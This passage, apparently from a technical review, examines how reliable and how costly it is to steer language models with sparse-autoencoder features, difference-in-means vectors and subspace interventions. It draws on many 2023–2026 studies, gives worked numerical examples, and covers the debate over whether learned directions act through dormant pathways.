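The filtered features came close to the best trained direction at layer 20 (0.630) and beat it at layer 31 (0.401). But better selection explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, three quarters of it was present before filtering, which Arad and colleagues suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the test, while the scores for the other methods cover all concepts. This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but it doesn't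 show that an SAE will have a good feature for whichever concept an operator needs.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. Output scores added only a little in this experiment, which suggests that bad labels were a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

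Ernst and colleagues also ran their method on AxBench. It scored about as well as recent trained directions when it changed as many attention coordinates as the residual stream has entries, and nearly as well when it changed about 1,000. When they changed 256 coordinates per concept in the 9B model, 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the edits, even though the concepts were very different. Much of a successful edit may therefore act on components that many concepts share, which would make side effects more likely.

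### Labels and causal effects

A label based on what activates a feature may not describe the effect of changing that feature. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports that, in Gemma-2-9B, three features with labels about JSON, a data format, produced valid JSON in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases, compared with 97.6% for a difference in means. Two other features made the model write in lowercase 91.1% and 92.2% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a difference in means, but their labels related to audio and punctuation, so a search for labels about lowercase would have missed them.

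Labels can fail even when the SAE has found the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines artificial data whose true features are known. A learned direction can match a true feature exactly even though the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. The match may also have the wrong sign. In one test model, steering such a direction the wrong way had a measured effect of exactly zero, because the nonlinear function cut off the change.

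In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature has the same effect each time by removing it from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recording how the scores of possible next words changed. In all three types of SAE, the changes rarely all pointed in roughly the same direction, as they would if the feature were a reliable way to control the model's output.

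Some features carry facts, such as which country a city is in. Their effects were often structured, but describing them usually took several directions. Other features support an operation, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Removing a copying feature lowers the score of whichever word the model was about to copy, so the effect differs between prompts even though the feature does the same job each time. Hoang and colleagues found far fewer features that support operations (4 to 78 per task and SAE), so there is less evidence about them.

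A feature's effect can also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B whose label described disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 97.2% of answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of −200, the share fell to 61.1%, and the share of answers that spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as before, so the model had not broken down. Steering a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B produced a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of obvious repetition. None of the other top features they screened in Qwen showed a clean switch, so it is unclear how common such switches are.

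Their most worrying result came from suppressing features in combination. Suppressing any one of three features in Qwen left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for pushes of about the same size in random directions and none of 360 for other sets of three features. Direction therefore mattered as well as size. Brain stimulation experiments have not yet made this kind of controlled comparison. Tests of one feature at a time would have missed the damage, as would the usual checks for repetition, which some steered texts passed even though their vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal.

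An operator therefore has to test a feature across contexts, strengths and combinations. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found no earlier method that predicts, without intervening, which features will steer stably and with few side effects.

### Neurons and directions on the same task

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares how well neurons, directions and SAEs can be used to make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the required answer is usually in a different language from the question. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the required language and the answers' relevance to the question.

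The neuron method measures how often each neuron is active on text in each language and selects those active mainly in a few languages. It then raises the activations of the target language's neurons according to their average activity in that language. Results were better when it also silenced the neurons of other languages, and improved slightly as the selection grew from 1% to 5% of neurons. This tests the neuron axes as a basis for steering, rather than control through a single neuron.

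The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The prompt is an instruction in English to respond in the target language.

| Target language | Difference in means | Language neurons | SAE | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.5 | 80.1 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| English | 95.9 | 98.8 | 51.2 | 7.1 |
| German | 95.4 | 96.5 | 51.2 | 70.6 |
| Persian | 79.0 | 85.1 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| Danish | 90.1 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 80.6 |
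| Norwegian | 88.8 | 69.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 27.4 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 52.7 | 6.2 | 83.8 |

The difference in means scored higher than the neuron method in 23 languages and lower in eight, with one tie. Most of these differences were small, and Danish, Norwegian and Romanian account for about half of the total gap. Related languages share neurons, so silencing the neurons for Norwegian and Swedish may also remove some that the model needs for Danish. But shared neurons cannot fully explain the gap, because the neuron method scored at least 94 for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which are also closely related.

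Directions are not always better than neurons. Linear probe directions averaged only 48.6, even though the probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. The SAE method used the difference in means among SAE features, not a single feature, and was restricted to the five layers with published SAEs. Its low score may reflect reconstruction error or too little training data in some languages, so it is weak evidence of how well a carefully chosen feature would do.

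Prompting scored only 7.1 when the target was English, because the model tended to answer in the language of the question even when told to use English. But prompting beat every form of steering for Georgian, Swahili and four other languages. The contrast with AxBench, where prompting beat the difference in means by a wide margin, probably reflects the difference in tasks. The choice of language affects every word of an answer, so a constant push suits it. To work a specific concept into an answer about something else, the model has to place it where it fits, and a constant push doesn't help with that.

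## Steering vectors and how consistently they work

The difference in means is the usual way to build a steering vector, and it beat language neurons and sparse features at making Llama answer in a chosen language. It needs a few hundred examples, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds almost no computation when the model runs. For many behaviors it works on average, but it often shifts the model's responses to individual inputs in the wrong direction.

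### Building the vector

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun (not the Braun of the fly experiments), traces the method to Turner and colleagues. In 2023 they subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the difference to make its text more positive. Panickssery and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages over hundreds of contrasts instead of using just one.

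Suppose engineers want to make a model more impatient. One question in the thesis offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. The engineers run the model on this question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. Each time, they record the residual stream at that letter, after a chosen layer. Subtracting the patient state from the impatient one removes much of what the two runs have in common, such as the wording of the question. They do the same for many other questions and average the differences:

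s = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the states for question i with the impatient and the patient answer, and n is the number of questions. While the model answers a new prompt, the engineers add a multiple of s to the residual stream at the same layer:

a′ = a + λs

The multiplier λ is the strength. Since s is also the difference between the average impatient state and the average patient state, a strength of 1 moves the average patient state onto the average impatient one. Every state moves by the same amount in the same direction. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* also adds it at the prompt's tokens.

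For most behaviors in Braun's thesis, steering vectors computed from 150 pairs of answers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors computed from 500 pairs (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Collecting more examples of the same kind would therefore barely change the vector.

### What layer and strength change

Panickssery and colleagues got the best results in the middle of the network, and a vector had much less effect when they applied it far from the layer it came from. Middle layers probably work best because early layers have not yet computed what the behavior depends on, while late layers leave little computation for the change to influence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, so they searched for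 the best layer before running their main experiments.

They then measured how behavior changes with strength. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones expressing the belief that life has no meaning, and recorded the probability of the answer that fit the persona. They varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, from 0 to 128. A single formula described the results:

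log(p / (1 − p)) = aλ + b + γN^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of the persona's answer, N is the number of examples, and b reflects how likely the model is to give that answer without steering or examples. The constant a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how the influence of the examples grows with N.

If a is 2 and b is −4, strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% when the prompt has no examples. The probability changes fastest near 50%. Examples in the prompt shift the whole curve of probability against strength. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach 50%, but at a strength of 1 it needs only four. A strength tuned on short prompts can therefore have a much larger effect later in a conversation if the conversation pushes in the same direction.

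Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. They got similar results with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. They fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and acknowledge that it describes these averages better than the raw data. The formula can help an operator choose a steering strength, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond to a particular input.

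The formula also holds only up to a certain steering strength, which for Llama 3.1 8B was about 3 for some personas and only 1.5 for others. At much higher strengths, the probability drifted toward 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, even when the prompt contained many examples. In free text, steering too strongly makes the output incoherent.

Braun's thesis gives two possible reasons. A large push may take activity off-manifold, so that later layers have to process states unlike any that occurred in training. The vector may also contain traces of unrelated features, which grow along with the intended one. A large push also shrinks the original state, because later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If the push is three times as long as the original state and at right angles to it, rescaling leaves the original state at about 32% of its former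 size (1/√10), so the model has much less information about the text it is supposed to continue. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, steering at a strength of 1 or −1 lowered scores on a broad exam of general knowledge by only a couple of percentage points.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) was an early study of how much the effect of CAA varies between inputs. On some inputs, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Part of the variation came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for answering "A" or "Yes", even though the training data were balanced between the possible answers.

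Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how consistently steering vectors work in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behavior or attitude. They built each vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. On average, steering raised the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior relative to the other answer, but it lowered that relative score on about a third of all test questions. The share of questions where it did so ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least.

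An average can hide failures on this scale. Suppose the effect of steering has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, and follows a normal distribution. Zero is then one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of inputs fall below it. Another 16% gain more than 2, twice the average. The share that moves the wrong way depends only on the ratio of the average to the standard deviation:

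| Average ÷ standard deviation | Inputs that move the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |

If a third of inputs moved the wrong way, the standard deviation of the steering effect would be more than twice its average, although the real figure pools behaviors that respond very differently.

A steering vector can have a statistically significant average effect and still move many inputs the wrong way. If its effects on 500 inputs were normally distributed with an average and a standard deviation of 1, the average would be 22 standard errors above zero. That would be very strong evidence that the vector works on average, but about 80 of the inputs would still have moved the wrong way. Increasing the steering strength λ may not help. If doubling λ doubles the effect on every input, the same 16% move the wrong way, and they move twice as far.

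Steering that shifts a model toward the unwanted answer does not always make the model give that answer. If the wanted answer leads by 5, it still leads after a loss of 1. Likewise, a gain of 1 is too small to change the answer when the unwanted one leads by 5. Operators care most about inputs where the two answers are close, and neither the average effect nor the share of shifts in the wrong direction measures how well steering works on those inputs.

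Braun and colleagues tested whether poorly chosen training prompts were the problem by building vectors from seven types of prompt. Some types added an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, or five examples of it. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. According to the thesis, the vectors shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type of prompt. For the six most steerable behaviors, this happened on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, and average effects were 2.12 to 3.15. For the six least steerable, it happened on about half, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

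The seven prompt types often gave quite different vectors for the same behavior, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one type were mostly easy to steer with the others, but there was much less overlap in which individual questions responded. For some pairs of types, questions that responded to one tended not to respond to the other. The behavior therefore largely determines how often steering fails, while the choice of training prompt influences which questions it fails on. Prompts with instructions also gave a stable vector from as few as 10 training pairs but didn't make steering more reliable, so a precisely estimated vector can still steer poorly.

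### Predicting which behaviors will respond

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict whether steering will succeed. The first is how closely the individual differences, aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, point in the same direction as their average. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). The second components cancel, so the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.6 with it. If the differences were instead (1, 4.9) and (1, −4.9), their lengths would be about the same, but the average would be only (1, 0) and the cosine 0.2. Almost all of what changes between the two answers would then differ from question to question.

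The thesis shows this cancellation in Llama. For the most steerable behaviors, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If the differences were equal in length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second, so even the best vectors match the individual differences only loosely. The lengths varied by a similar proportion for all behaviors, which suggests that the main problem is inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent size. Cancellation also shortens the vector, so a strength of 1 is a weaker push for the least steerable behaviors. That may partly explain their smaller average effect, but it is less likely to explain why a larger share of their inputs moves the wrong way.

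The second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two groups of states. Braun projects every state onto the line through the two averages and computes

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projected groups and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. Averages of 1 and −1 with variances of 1 give a d′ of 2, and variances of 4 reduce it to 1. For behaviors that are hard to steer, the two groups overlapped heavily along this line. Yet a classifier could find another direction that separated the same groups almost completely. This is another case of the gap between decoding and control.

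Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors in six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the two groups, summed over all coordinates of the residual stream. If the vector has length 2 and each group has a total variance of 10, the SNR is 0.2.

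They compared these predictors with steerability, defined as how steeply the average gap between the two answers rises with steering strength. Across all models, the SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled separately for differences between datasets and between layers.

To find out why the SNR works, they also generated artificial activations by adding a known "true" direction to a random mixture of other features. They could then check how close the difference in means came to the true direction.

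| Predictor | Correlation with steerability in the six models | Correlation with closeness to the true direction in artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Agreement of the differences with their average | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| How easily a flat boundary separates the groups in few dimensions | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

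In the artificial data, the SNR correlated only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that steering fails when the difference in means misses the behavior's true direction. This is plausible, but the artificial data was built with a single true direction. A real behavior may not have one, in which case a better estimate of the direction would not help. Braun favors this second explanation, arguing in a thesis that a fixed shift is too simple to produce some behaviors. The remedy would be cleaner data under the first explanation and a more flexible edit under the second, but both studies rely on correlations, which can't establish which explanation is right.

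The predictors are still useful for screening, since an engineer can compute them from the training activations before steering anything. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai predict the average response, so a high SNR in their results doesn't guarantee that few inputs will move the wrong way. Braun's thesis connects both of its predictors to the share of inputs that move the wrong way, but in only one model. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether vectors with good scores degrade longer texts.

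### Results across 36 models

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models using other methods and found large differences between them. It covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital and translating a word. Language models usually do such tasks well after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and the study tested whether steering could replace those examples.

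The function vector method averages the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) over prompts that contain examples, then adds the sum of these averages to the model's state on a prompt without examples. The task vector method replaces the whole state at one layer with a state recorded on a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues counted how many combinations of model and task surpassed a given fraction of the same model's accuracy with five examples.

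| Method | More than 50% of five-example accuracy | More than 75% | More than 90% | More than 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are best-case results, because they use the best layer, strength and number of attention heads found for each combination. The best settings varied widely. On the task of naming capitals, for example, one Mistral model did not respond until the function vector included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, although the method is based on the assumption that a handful are enough. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained which models responded.

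They also tested DoLa, which adjusts the model's word probabilities by comparing its last layer with an earlier one, without adding a vector. On a truthfulness test, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0.26 to 0.32, made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. Its developers had reported results only for the original Llama family.

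These results don't directly contradict those of Tan and colleagues, because function vectors and task vectors aren't built from contrasting answers. A behavior could be hard to steer with CAA in every model, while the success of other methods could depend more on the model. An operator can't assume that a method that worked in several models will work in a new one.

### Side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark originally called SteeringControl, tested five ways of building and using directions on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The score for the intended effect is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closed, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 25%. The side-effect score is the square root of the average squared change on all the other tests. If one test rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and two stay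 the same, the average change is zero, but the side-effect score is about 7 points. Squaring prevents opposite changes from canceling, but it also means that random fluctuations raise the score.

The results depended on the combination of method, model and target. Two methods, one of them CAA, closed about half of the gap when they steered Llama away from making up facts, but almost no method did this well in Gemma or Qwen. Steering against social bias never closed more than 20% of the gap. Steering to keep answers faithful to a supplied text shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Social behaviors such as flattering the user were the most vulnerable to side effects, whereas reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

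Siu and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first discards any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against made-up content was more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. The second applies the vector only when the prompt resembles those the vector is meant for. This generally worked well against made-up content, though in one case it still left Llama with far more explicit social bias. It worked poorly against bias because the prompts that test for bias are too similar to ordinary ones, so the vector was often active when it should not have been.

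*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* built a difference-in-means steering vector for each of 67 behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed their own behavior. Each of these also changed 22 to 33 other behaviors on average. The typical side effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions.

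About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. Many side effects may therefore be by-products of a change in how much the model elaborates. Comparing the directions of two vectors, which engineers often do to predict whether one will affect the other's behavior, explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that the similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, while their effects on each other's behavior can be opposite. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A better method uses unsteered text to estimate how the effect of steering will spread through later layers. It correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged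 as major side effects, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test but not to replace testing.

Prompting is still the baseline that steering methods are judged against. AxBench had checked side effects only on relevance and fluency, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and safety. It compared 23 methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model, but those that did also caused more side effects overall. Within a method, increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

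Yang and colleagues also applied vectors trained on English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The answers often expressed the concept about as clearly as in English, but they became less relevant and less fluent. An operator who checked only for the concept would have missed this decline in quality.

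## Subspace interventions and the problem of false handles

Steering with a vector adds the same vector to every state. A subspace intervention can instead replace a state's components along several directions at once, often with values from another input. Researchers use such interventions both to control models and to study how they work, but an edit that controls a model may be weak evidence of how the model works.

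### Exchanging part of a state

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which tests whether a network works like a simple algorithm. Researchers pick a base input, a source input and one of the algorithm's intermediate variables. They work out what the algorithm would output for the base input if that variable had the value it takes on the source input. Then they make the corresponding interchange intervention in the network and check whether the network's output matches.

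The hard part is finding what to exchange. DAS rotates the activity space, exchanges a few coordinates, and rotates back. It learns the rotation by gradient descent, favoring rotations for which the network's outputs match the algorithm's, and it leaves the network's own weights alone. If b and s are the states for the base and source inputs, and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the edited state is

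b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Rb is the base state's position within the subspace. The formula replaces it with the source state's position, Rs, and changes nothing perpendicular to the subspace. For a single direction v, the formula becomes b′ = b + (v·s − v·b)v.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a 20-degree rotation, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Suppose researchers want to change p from 0 to 1 in the first state. Copying neuron 1's value from the second state gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". They can instead copy the second state's projection onto the direction v = (0.94, 0.34). This projection is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so copying it adds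 v to the first state and gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the answer changes to "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs were equal or both unequal. They tested whether the network follows an algorithm that first decides whether each pair is equal. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search (chance was about 0.5). These are the best of three runs, measured on training data.

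A subspace can get a perfect score without separately representing the variable it was tested for. In BERT, an early language model, a 256-dimensional subspace behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the subspace held the two words rather than a separate record of the relation between them. The equality network's subspace passed the same check because it could not be split into the identities of the objects.

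### Learning what to write into the subspace

Representation finetuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, turns this test into a method of control. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces the source state with a learned function of the current state h:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

Training adjusts R, W and c to make the desired output more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. If W equals R, the edit adds Rᵀc, which is an ordinary steering vector. If W is zero, the edit moves every state to position c within the subspace. In general, the size and direction of the edit depend on the state. This flexibility requires more parameters, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that a subspace of four or more dimensions is often enough.

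On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, LoReFT raised the average accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama to 80.2%, compared with 74.7% for finetuning with LoRA, which trained about 27 times as many parameters. On four arithmetic tests, LoReFT scored 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that the edit's influence fades over the long worked solutions that arithmetic requires, since LoReFT changes only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. LoReFT can still do well on long text. When Llama 2 7B was trained to follow instructions, a judge model rated its answers above a reference model's 85.6% of the time with LoReFT and 80.9% with full finetuning.

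LoReFT also did much better than the difference in means on AxBench, but that comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several dimensions. LoReFT trains its edit to produce the desired text, whereas the difference in means only averages activations.

### Filtering a steering vector through a subspace

A subspace can also improve a single steering vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, proposed a way to remove unrelated features, such as topic or style, that happen to differ between the training texts. Their method compares one target concept with many others:

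A = S_target − (r/m) Σ S_other

v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

Each matrix S measures how far the states for one concept spread from the common center, μ_all, in every direction. The parameter r sets how heavily to penalize the spread of the m other concepts. The method keeps the k directions where A is largest, along which the target's states spread widely and the others' do not. P projects the target's average displacement onto these directions. The result is one vector, which engineers add to the residual stream as usual.

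The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Filtered vector | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Xenos and colleagues got similar results in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The filtered vector beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, and its AxBench scores were 75 to 151% higher than those of the difference in means. Prompting still scored highest on AxBench. They tuned k and r separately for each concept, but the filtered vector did best in 10 of the 12 comparisons even with the same settings throughout. In a blind study, 23 people ranked the methods they compared in the same order as the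 judge model did.

They also tested the filter by adding a known confound to the training texts. When about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics, an unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the topic direction explicitly. This supports Bhattarai and Alhanai's view that steering often fails because the difference in means misses the right direction.

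The filtered vector also remained more effective in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the difference in means. This test covered only five concepts. All of these experiments use the subspace only to choose the vector, so none of them tests a single vector against an edit that overwrites several coordinates.

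### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an exchange can change behavior through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Neuron 3 carries the signal.

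Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful exchange should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What is exchanged | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base state's projection onto v is 0.71 and the source state's is 3.54. The exchange adds the difference, 2.83, times v, which raises neurons 1 and 2 by 2 each. Neither neuron works alone, but together they have exactly the same effect as neuron 3, because neuron 1 differs between the inputs and neuron 2 affects the output. The edited state is off-manifold because neuron 2 is never active in normal operation.

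Transformer MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts that mention two people, such as Mary and John, then describe John giving something to the other, but stop just before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass the position of the repeated name through the residual stream, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

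They used DAS to find one direction for this position in the MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What is exchanged | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
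| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Every coordinate | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and exchanging all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three exchanges had similar effects. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads do not read. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This makes it hard to argue that the direction reflects something the MLP learned.

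They found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Directions in several MLP layers changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Changing a fact by editing a layer's weights can work the same way, which helps explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

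### How much of the objection survives

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part. In the copying network, neuron 3 itself fails the test. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an exchange along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

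This calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. The exchange formula requires rescaling it to length 1, and it then gives 5. But the mixed direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two. This happens because the network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the axes can make the mixed direction play the role of neuron 3.

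Adding a second output that reads only neuron 3 resolves the ambiguity, because neuron 1 is then the only disconnected dimension. Neuron 3 has no disconnected part, so exchanging it still has its full effect. Removing the disconnected part of the mixed direction leaves only neuron 2, and exchanging that has no effect. Exchanging neuron 3 changes both outputs to 5, whereas exchanging the mixed direction changes the first to 5 and leaves the second at 1. This difference matters to an operator because a false handle can leave the original information in place for any other part of the model that reads it.

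The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction switched the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failed search. They add that a large fractional drop in preference can mean very little. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the prediction is the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components contribute to the answer, so three with effects of this size could together switch the prediction. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may be specific to that pair and have nothing to do with how the model recalls facts in general.

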